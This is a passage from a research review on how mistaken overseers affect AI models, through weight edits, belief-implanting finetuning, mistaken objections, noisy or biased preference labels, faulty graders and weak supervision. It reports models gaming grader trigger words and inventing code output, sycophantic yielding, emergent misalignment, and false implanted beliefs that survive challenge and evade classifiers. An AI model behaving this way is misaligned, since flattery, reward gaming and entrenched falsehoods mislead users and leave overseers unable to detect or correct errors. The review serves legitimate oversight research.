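After an edit, an answer counts as correct if it follows from the false facts, even if it is untrue. The score therefore measures how often the falsehood spreads to multi-step answers. With ROME, it spread to only 7.4% of them when the model answered directly, but to 19.9% when the model reasoned step by step. Reasoning probably raises the score because the model writes down the edited fact and then builds on it, so reasoning spreads an overseer's mistake to more answers. The scores don't show whether the remaining answers were the old, true ones or new errors.

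These models are old, and no real overseer would make an error as obvious as crediting James Watt with *WALL-E*. Still, later work found similar weaknesses. In *DocMEdit*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite the introductions of Wikipedia articles to include new facts. All the updates were true, so the test measures only the side effects of correct edits. On Llama 2, MEMIT raised the score for including the right new names from 0.5 to 2.5 out of 100, but lowered the score for keeping names in the unaffected text from 55.4 to 34.9. A method that looked up the new facts and put them in the prompt scored 23.9 for new names and 49.2 for keeping existing ones.

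### Contradiction or spread

Researchers want an edit to also change everything that follows from the new fact. If the new fact is false, this spread can also do harm. Suppose a hospital edits its model to say that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't. If the edit doesn't spread, the model calls the drug safe when someone asks directly, but still leaves it off a list of drugs for pregnant patients. An edit that spreads well puts the drug on that list too.

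Say that 20 other facts follow from the edited one, and that any the edit doesn't reach keep their old, true answers:

| | Spreads poorly | Spreads well |
|---|---|---|
| Related facts that change | 2 | 16 |
| False answers, including the edited fact | 3 | 17 |
| Related answers that contradict the edit | 18 | 4 |
| Chance of finding a contradiction by checking 3 related facts | 100% | 51% |

A false edit that spreads poorly to related answers does less damage and is easier to find, because the model's answers contradict each other. But the contradictions help only if somebody looks for them and can work out which answer is true. A method that stops a false edit from spreading would usually stop a true correction too.

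### What should a rational reasoner change?

These tests assume that there is a right answer to what else should change. Philosophers have studied this problem since well before language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the dominant theory, called AGM after the initials of its three authors. If K is everything a person believes and p is a new belief, then the revised set of beliefs is

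K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The person first gives up enough beliefs that "not p" no longer follows from the rest, then adds p and all its consequences. There are usually several sets of beliefs the person could give up. AGM theorists suggest giving up the least *entrenched* beliefs, those that explain the least, so the person should give up a single observation before a law of nature.

AGM's Success rule requires the reasoner to accept p, and its Consistency rule requires the resulting beliefs to be consistent if p is. A rank-one edit is designed to satisfy Success but has no step that ensures Consistency. It changes what the layer returns for the Space Needle without checking for other stored facts that imply the tower is in Seattle.

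Even a perfect reasoner may not know which other beliefs to change after an edit. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which leaves open whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. More absurd edits are even harder. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought cheese back to Earth. The 2023 ripple benchmark avoids most of this problem by testing only facts within two steps of the edit.

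Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate how a model's answers should change after an edit. They trained a small model on sentences about invented facts, where a person's education, for instance, made some occupations more likely. They then edited one fact at a time and compared the model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. When an edit should have changed a related answer, the model got the edited fact right every time but the related one only 1% of the time. They tested only one editing method, on a model with 83 million parameters, so a larger model might do better.

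The Bayesian reasoner also treats an edit as evidence of limited weight. Suppose it has read ten sentences saying that someone studied at university A, and B is the only alternative. Each university starts with a count of one. If an edit in favor of B counts as n more sentences, then

P(B) = (1 + n) / (12 + n)

At n = 5, the probability of B is 35%, so A remains the better answer. The probability rises to 66% at n = 20 and reaches 95% at n = 208. Hase and colleagues gave each edit either a weight of n = 1,000 or just enough weight to reach 95%, so their test also assumes a reliable editor. A lower weight would suit an overseer who is often wrong, but standard editing methods have no setting for the weight.

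AGM's success rule requires a reasoner to accept any new claim it is asked to revise its beliefs with. It is the most controversial of AGM's rules for revision, because some claims may be too implausible for a rational person to accept on any evidence. Hase and colleagues criticize editing benchmarks for never specifying whether a model should accept every edit or resist false ones. They mostly have untrustworthy users in mind. An honest but mistaken overseer is a harder case, because the model would have to doubt someone it normally has good reason to trust.

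### How firmly a model holds a false fact

Because a rank-one edit leaves so much related knowledge in place, a model might abandon the false fact when someone questions it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, in three ways:

- a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20
- AlphaEdit, a newer method that edits weights directly
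- *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web text

The last method trains on text, and the training procedure determines which weights change, so it is closer to output-level correction than to a rank-one edit.

To test one of the false facts, that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, Slocum and colleagues asked the models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models generally applied the false facts in such tasks. AlphaEdit often installed one aspect of a fact without the rest. It had to work from a list of single-sentence claims, which is a disadvantage when the false fact is a detailed story.

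They then challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. Models given the false fact in a prompt often gave it up, and AlphaEdit also did poorly. Models trained on documents mostly kept the false fact and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

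Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six false facts, then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens with instructions to look for contradictions. The extra reasoning made almost no difference. In one transcript, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F, the false value it had been trained on. An overseer who mistakenly trains a model like this on a false fact can't rely on it to correct the error by reasoning.

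Plausible falsehoods were much more stable than implausible ones. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell false statements from true ones using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. It caught most of the implanted facts, but missed all the false ones about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. A competent overseer's mistakes are usually plausible, so they are likely to be the hardest to dislodge or detect.

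Larger models may not be any harder to edit with false facts. Training on documents became more effective in larger models, although in the small steering test with the caracara, larger models became incoherent before they gave the false answer.

#### False facts in the prompt

An overseer can remove a false fact from a prompt by deleting it, so prompting is the easiest of the three methods to reverse. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model believe facts in its prompt as strongly as facts it learns from training documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag. They counted the model as believing a fact if it acted as if the fact were true and didn't name the prompt as its source. On simple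 questions, the belief rate rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000.

When the original model went along with a false fact in the tag, its output almost always included the source of the fact. This is useful if the overseer is wrong, because a reader can see that the claim came from an instruction. The trained model's output included the source less often, and it sometimes invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated. Further training that rewarded leaving out the source made these mentions even less frequent. Sutradhar and Roger intend the method for safety tests and don't recommend it for deployed models.

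Training also changed the model's activations. The researchers decoded the activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact, but nearly disappeared after training. Training therefore removed a signal that an auditor could have used to find the overseer's error.

Under repeated objections such as "Are you sure?", the tag worked less well than training on documents about a single fact. But single-fact training weakened the model's general ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", while the tag method preserved most of that ability. The tag method was reversible only at the lowest of three training speeds. At the two higher speeds, the model treated false facts as true even without the tag.

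### Many edits

Successive edits can interfere with each other in the toy layer. Suppose the overseer notices that the layer now places the landmark with the rare key in Paris, and edits its value back to (1, 0). The formula now gives W the rows (0.6, 1) and (0.4, 0). That landmark is back in Seattle, but the Space Needle's value is now (1.6, 0.4), which also means Seattle. The second edit has undone the first, which was false here but could just as easily have been a true correction.

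In general, an edit at key k* changes the value for another key k by

(v* − Wk*) × (kᵀC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

so the interference depends on how much the two keys overlap. ROME calculates C once, from ordinary text, and therefore gives earlier edits no special protection.

Small shifts also add up. If each edit moves an unrelated answer's score by 0.01 and the margin is 0.24, then 25 edits in the same direction are enough to change the answer. If the directions are random, it takes almost 600 edits for the typical total shift to reach the margin, because that total grows with the square root of the number of edits.

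Experiments confirm that accumulated edits damage models even when the new facts are true, as with the medical models that Zhu and colleagues edited. *Navigating the Dual Facets* examines whether C limits ROME's damage to general abilities, and *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) proposes a further constraint for sequential edits.

An overseer who makes 1,000 edits and is wrong 5% of the time leaves up to 50 false facts, plus the side effects of all 1,000 edits. Being more careful reduces only the number of false facts. To limit the side effects, she has to make fewer edits or use a method that interferes less.

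### Finding and undoing an edit

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to undo false edits without the original weights or any record of what had changed. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition finds them and sorts them by size. A rank-one edit has to be strong to override the old fact, so much of it tends to end up in the largest pieces. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of these from the edited matrix and checked the model's next word. These are the best results for each model after a single ROME edit:

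| Model | Pieces removed | Original answer returns | False answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method works worse on the newer models, where the edit is spread over more pieces. It also removes the false answer better than it restores the old one. One edit had made Llama 3 say that the singer Doug Paisley was Belgian. After the repair, the model called him American, although it had originally said Canadian. On six standard language tasks, the repaired Llama 3 did about as well as the edited one.

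The same method can reveal that someone has edited a matrix. As Youssef and colleagues removed more pieces of it, GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations of an unrelated text if its weights had been edited and 1.37 if they hadn't. For Llama 3, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. They also trained models to predict the new object from the edited weights alone. These models were 88% to almost 100% accurate on familiar types of fact and at least 85% accurate on unfamiliar ones.

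These methods detect edits but not whether the new fact is true. A hospital that removed every edit it found would lose its good corrections too. But a person who knows that someone inserted "Paris" can check that specific fact.

Training a model on documents leaves traces as well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models trained on false facts, including one about a drug approval, and found signs of the training subject by comparing the models' activations before and after training. This comparison requires a copy of the original model.

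An honest overseer, unlike a saboteur, can keep a copy of the original model and a log of her edits. But editing the Space Needle's location back to Seattle may not restore that model. ROME would search for a new value that produces "Seattle", and that value could differ from the original in what else it encodes about the building. Philosophers disagree about a similar case. AGM's Recovery rule requires that if someone gives up a belief and later readopts it, they also regain every belief they lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later tells them that Cleopatra did have a child, they have no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

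Subtracting the logged change from the weights undoes an edit exactly only if no later edit depended on it. In the toy layer, subtracting the first edit after the second has been made would give the rare-key landmark a value of (2.6, −1.6) instead of the (1, 0) that the overseer chose. It is safer to restore the saved copy and reapply the later edits, except those made only to repair the mistake's side effects.

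## Output-level correction by overseers who are wrong

When an overseer objects in text, the model can still repeat its old answer, unlike after a knowledge edit. The harm from a mistaken objection therefore depends on how readily the model changes its answer.

### Telling a model that a right answer is wrong

Researchers measure how models respond to wrong corrections by asking a question and then disputing the model's answer. The objection is a wrong correction whenever the first answer was right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early result from 2023, in which asking only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of classifications across ten models.

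Small models still give in often. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, put math and medical questions to three open models and disputed the answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the last of which cited a source. The finished models abandoned right answers at rates of 43%, 46% and 68%. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models, from the Qwen and Llama families, gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers after objections. When the same objections followed a wrong answer, the models found the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

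These rates determine how reliable an overseer has to be for her objections to do more good than harm:

change in accuracy per objection = q × r − (1 − q) × c

Here q is the share of the overseer's objections that target a wrong answer, r is the share of wrong answers the model then repairs, and c is the share of right answers it gives up when she objects. She breaks even, fixing as many answers as she spoils, when q = c / (c + r), which is about 77% for the Qwen model and 75% for the Llama model. If she overrode yes-or-no answers herself, she would break even at 50%. A mistaken objection does less damage than a mistaken override because these models keep their right answer more than half the time, but they also seldom repair a wrong answer when the objection is justified.

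The rates also depend on how long the model's reply can be. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) disputed the answers of four small open models without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens (a few sentences), its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If its initial accuracy had been 80%, for example, it would have abandoned less than 4% of its right answers. So an overseer who objects to every answer can still improve a model's accuracy if the model has enough tokens to check its work.

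#### Frontier models

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how often eleven frontier models changed their answers after an objection. Models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again, so Huang and Zhang subtracted the rate at which each model did that.

On 240 short moral dilemmas, the models that gave in to an opposing opinion were mostly different from those that gave in to a plain challenge. Compared with no objection, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge added only 5 points. Claude Opus 5 didn't give in to either. Across the models, the effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on dilemmas where the model's own verdicts were split than on those where it always gave the same verdict. Models are therefore less likely to give in to objections when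 their verdicts are consistent, though they sometimes still do.

Huang and Zhang also tested the models on arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. When faced with an opposing opinion, it gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A single "flip rate" would count both models' changed answers as giving in.

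Writing out its reasoning can make a model more likely to keep its answer when challenged, whether the answer is right or wrong. When Sonnet 4.6's first answer included a full and correct derivation, it abandoned that answer only 4 to 6 points more often after an objection than without one. When the first answer gave only the result, the difference was 17 to 32 points. The model was also more likely to keep a wrong answer under plain challenges if it had given a flawed derivation for it. The effect of correct derivations was less clear on a new set of problems.

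*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training a model not to yield to objections that contain no new information can also make it less likely to accept relevant evidence. A model's disagreement also helps only if the overseer notices it. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated false statements after reading a model's reply. When the reply contradicted the statement indirectly, German and English speakers rated the statement inaccurate less than 29% of the time. Explicit refutations raised this to 44% and 47%. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained the disagreement.

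### What a detailed correction changes

Overseers often explain what they think is wrong. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested how much the explanation matters. They replayed 300 patient cases, mostly from cardiology, to clinical AI systems one stage at a time, so that each system knew only what doctors could have known by then. At the first decision that an automated judge considered a serious error, they froze the case and continued it in four ways:

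- with no correction
- with a bare rejection that asked the system to reconsider
- with a structured correction that gave the problem, the right action and the reason
- with the same content in ordinary prose

Annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the next two stages for 150 of these errors, and senior physicians settled their larger disagreements.

| Feedback | Error gone at the next stage | Error gone and decision defensible | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
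|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | – | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 15.0% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 56.0% | 30.2% |
| Same content in prose | 72.6% | – | – |

A bare rejection did little better than no feedback. Detailed corrections removed about three times as many errors, but new problems appeared after them more often. Whether the corrections were structured or written in prose made little difference to either result. The automated judge, which scored all 236 errors from one hospital, found new problems after 45.1% of structured corrections and 45.2% of prose ones.

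A correction stays in the conversation, so one that was right when given can cause harm later. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying corrections after the patient's condition or test results had changed. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction, compared with 13% after a bare rejection.

The study probably contains some wrong corrections, although it did not insert any on purpose. A language model drafted the corrections, and the annotators rated 72% of them clinically valid and thought 9% introduced a risk of their own. The reviewers confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150 original decisions. For those 84, a structured correction removed the disputed problem 54 percentage points more often than a bare rejection did, compared with 49 points for all 150. For the other 66, the difference was about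 42 points, ignoring sampling weights. The systems therefore seem to have followed detailed corrections almost as readily when the reviewers had not confirmed a mistake.

Even clinicians often disagree about what counts as a mistake. When ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions in a pilot study, their agreement on whether each contained an error was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

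### Random mistakes in preference labels

A mistaken objection affects one conversation. A mistaken preference label affects the model itself, but only in combination with thousands of other labels. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that they accidentally click the wrong answer a share ε of the time. The labels then favor A with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

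If p is 0.90 and ε is 0.20, p′ is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)). The random mistakes reduce this difference from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still gets the higher reward.

| True preference for A | Log-odds | With 20% of labels flipped | Log-odds |
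|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

The preference's distance from 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, just as a steering vector does when some of its examples have swapped labels. The order of the answers reverses only if more than half the labels are wrong, but the strongest preferences shrink most. The 99% preference starts out about eleven times as strong as the 60% one and ends up less than six times as strong, so the reward model becomes worse at telling a serious fault from a minor one.

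More labels help to recover the order. If the preference is nearly even and 20% of labels are flipped at random, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels (1 / 0.6²) to be as sure which answer is better as they would be without the flips.

In experiments, random mistakes do cause a gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on partly random labels and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers:

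| Share of labels replaced at random | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. About half of the random labels presumably favor the better answer by luck, so in the 50% condition closer to a quarter of the labels are wrong. Accuracy fell little on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

Real datasets may contain more mistakes than that. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, are noisy. If these were all random flips, a response that people prefer 90% of the time would be labeled as preferred only 59% of the time. Such estimates are uncertain, because a label counted as noisy can reflect a real difference in taste. But *RLTHF* (2025) got better training results after reversing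 the 25% of labels in the same dataset that conflicted with a model's judgments, so many of those labels were probably wrong.

### Mistakes that all point the same way

Now suppose raters still get about 20% of the comparisons wrong (slightly less, since careful raters also split 90 to 10), but all their mistakes favor flattery. In a fifth of the comparisons, raters choose between a flattering wrong answer and a blunt right one, and they prefer the right one only 10% of the time when they should prefer it 90% of the time. They make no mistakes in the other comparisons. The reward model then learns log-odds of −2.20 for the right answer in the flattery cases and +2.20 everywhere else. Collecting more labels only makes the model more certain to reward flattery.

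Comparing raters with one another may not reveal their errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions can develop the same bias, so they agree with each other while all being wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate chance of a flipped label for each comparison, based on its content, instead of assuming one error rate for the whole dataset.

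Training can then amplify the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of the change depends, to a first approximation, on whether answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than the others. In the simplest case, all endorsing answers have the same reward, which is higher than that of all other answers by Δ. The standard formula for this kind of training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by

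e^(Δ/β)

where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. With Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the odds rise 7.4-fold, so a model that endorsed the user's belief 20% of the time would end up doing so 65% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent any increase.

It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in real models comes from biased raters. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage of training, using three tests on each of three models. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Before that stage, when the models had learned only from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward gaps caused a drift in every configuration they tried.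 Both results can be right, because the theory predicts an increase only when the preference data reward agreement. A developer who adds strongly biased feedback could get a much larger effect than Yang and colleagues found.

#### Graders with built-in faults

Experimenters can't easily give human raters a precise bias, so the cleanest experiments use automatic graders. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models on arithmetic problems by rewarding answers that a grader accepted. They then gave the grader various faults. The accuracy figures here come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

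| Grader's fault | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% accuracy |
| Moderate random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

Wrongly rejecting good answers did surprisingly little harm. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Wrongly accepting bad answers was more dangerous because the models learned to produce them.

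The two trigger words had such different effects because they came with different behavior. A model that opened with "Certainly" usually still worked through the problem, but one that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the *conditional advantage*, which is how far above or below average a correct grader scores answers containing a trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value mostly disappeared during training.

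A grader's error rate before training doesn't reliably predict how much damage it will do. In one comparison, one grader accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, while another accepted errors in only one direction. The second grader made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results. The damage is also hard to see in the training scores, because a faulty grader gives near-perfect scores once the model has learned the trigger. Using a correct grader at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the models kept using the trigger in most cases.

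Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion across their survey. For random mistakes, the learning signal shrinks by

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If both shares are ε, this is the factor 1 − 2ε again. But some models tolerate more mistakes than others. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the more reassuring results may not hold for other models.

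### Learning from a supervisor who knows less

A model trained on the answers of an overseer who knows less than it does can still outperform her. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial share of the performance gap between them. For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% after training on correct labels, a score of 78% after training on the supervisor's answers recovers 18 of the 30 missing points.

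A student can be more accurate than its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. On yes-or-no questions, the student's gain is the number of the supervisor's wrong answers it rejects minus the number of right answers it rejects. If it disagrees with the supervisor on 20 questions out of 100, and the supervisor was wrong on 17 of those, the student answers 14 more questions correctly than the supervisor (17 minus 3).

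Researchers have several explanations for why students reject incorrect labels rather than correct ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual assumption that the strong model already represents the task well, so the weak labels only have to bring out what it has already learned. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a theory in which the student improves because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes, and other work in which the gain grows with the mismatch between the two models. Stopping training early can also help, because the student has less time to learn the mistakes.

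This form of recovery has limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its framework, that training on biased weak labels doesn't lead to the right answer in general, even with unlimited data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that when the data changed between training and use, the strong model often performed worse than its weak supervisors. They improved the results by combining several supervisors and learning to give the more accurate ones more weight. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing supervisors by what the student inherits from them instead of by their accuracy.

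A supervisor's mistakes are especially hard to reject when the model would have made them too. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewarded models for matching reference answers, some of which were the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose, with no safe threshold. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss over five math tests of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. Improved training algorithms hardly helped. An overseer who shares the model's misconceptions would therefore strengthen those misconceptions.

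### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model on bad answers to one kind of request can also make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated ones, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When Herbster and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, its share of misaligned answers on a broad test rose from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the trained model towards honesty only partly reversed this, reducing the share to between 21% and 24%.

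*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) repeated the experiment with incorrect advice in several fields. Some was absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, and some contained subtle technical errors. Both kinds caused broad misalignment, and the subtle advice caused slightly more. This is a concern even for competent overseers, whose mistakes are more likely to be subtle.

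However, these datasets poorly represent an honest overseer, because they consist of bad answers and she would usually be right. The apparent purpose of an answer matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the same flawed code appears as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappears. One interpretation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such answers, and flawed code for a class doesn't suggest a malicious one. An honest mistake might not suggest one either, but these experiments don't test that.

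The same paper supports this interpretation by identifying a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning and are common to bad data from four unrelated fields. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more fields made the misalignment worse.

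Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also trace part of the effect to the original model. Its activations on the test questions, recorded before any bad training, could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad spread as contested. The behavior also depends on the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful actions.

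### What decides between recovery and spread

Weak-to-strong training and emergent misalignment both involve training a student on wrong answers. The student can learn not to repeat the mistakes in weak-to-strong training, but it can generalize them in emergent misalignment. The difference most likely depends on whether the mistakes share a pattern that is easy to learn.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 training answers are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated, the model has to memorize 200 exceptions to reproduce them, while the other 800 answers support what it has already learned. Stopping training early then leaves most of the exceptions unlearned. If all 200 wrong answers flatter the user, the model can reproduce them by learning one habit, which it can also apply to questions outside the training data. Early stopping offers less protection in this case because a model can learn a single habit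 quickly.

The results with faulty graders are the best direct evidence for this explanation, because Egashira and colleagues changed only the pattern of mistakes and kept the task and models the same. The comparison between weak-to-strong training and emergent misalignment is much less controlled. These experiments differ in their tasks, in the share of wrong answers and in whether the answers seem malicious, and any of these differences could contribute to the different outcomes.

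An overseer's careless mistakes affect a model differently from mistaken beliefs. If a tired radiologist mislabels X-rays at random, the model mostly just learns more slowly. But if a radiologist mistakenly believes that a certain shadow is always harmless, the labels give the model a simple rule to learn, which it can then apply to every patient with such a shadow.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

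A shared bias in feedback has affected a deployed model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too eager to please. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

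The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's assessment was early and covered several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem the new reward caused.

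The users who pressed thumbs-up may have been right about what they liked, but OpenAI was mistaken to treat their immediate approval as a measure of a good answer. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's community forum.

Before the launch, OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some expert testers reported that the new model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the company's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, its other automatic tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the model. OpenAI launched it based on those results and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it had the same fault as the training signal. It measured approval, so a model that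 had learned to win approval would do well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

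OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It could easily restore the old version of the model because it had kept it. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a rollback could not undo what users had already done on the faulty model's advice.

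## Experiments that put both channels side by side

Most of the experiments so far corrected a model through a single channel, so comparing the channels means comparing different models, tasks and overseers. One exception compared concept noise with answer noise in bird classifiers, and the other compared feature steering with prompting. A few other studies examine both channels on the same task, but only one of them includes an overseer who makes mistakes.

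### Letting the model decide when to ask

With an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the overseer decides what to correct. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides when to consult her. For each concept and for the final answer, the system either gives its own value or defers to hers. She can be wrong about a concept or about the final answer.

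The ideal loss for each concept, and for the answer, is

- 0 if the system decides for itself and is right
- 1 if it decides for itself and is wrong
- λ if it consults her and she is right
- λ + 1 if it consults her and she is wrong

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the cost of consulting her. The system should therefore ask when

P(system wrong) > λ + P(overseer wrong)

This is the override condition with a penalty, λ, for asking. If the system has a 30% chance of being wrong about a bone spur and the radiologist has a 20% chance, it should ask her only if λ is below 0.1.

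Minimizing this loss directly is computationally intractable, so Pugnana and colleagues train on a smooth substitute. Let Ψ(k) be the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to option k, where "defer" is one of the options. The substitute loss is

- Ψ(true value) + (1 − λ) × Ψ(defer), if the overseer was right about this training case
- Ψ(true value) + λ × the sum of Ψ(k) over all options except "defer", if she was wrong

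Training teaches the system to defer to the overseer on cases like those she got right and to decide for itself on cases like those she got wrong. This requires both her judgments on the training data and the true values. Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimizing the substitute loss also minimizes the ideal loss, provided that the predictors share no parameters and are trained separately.

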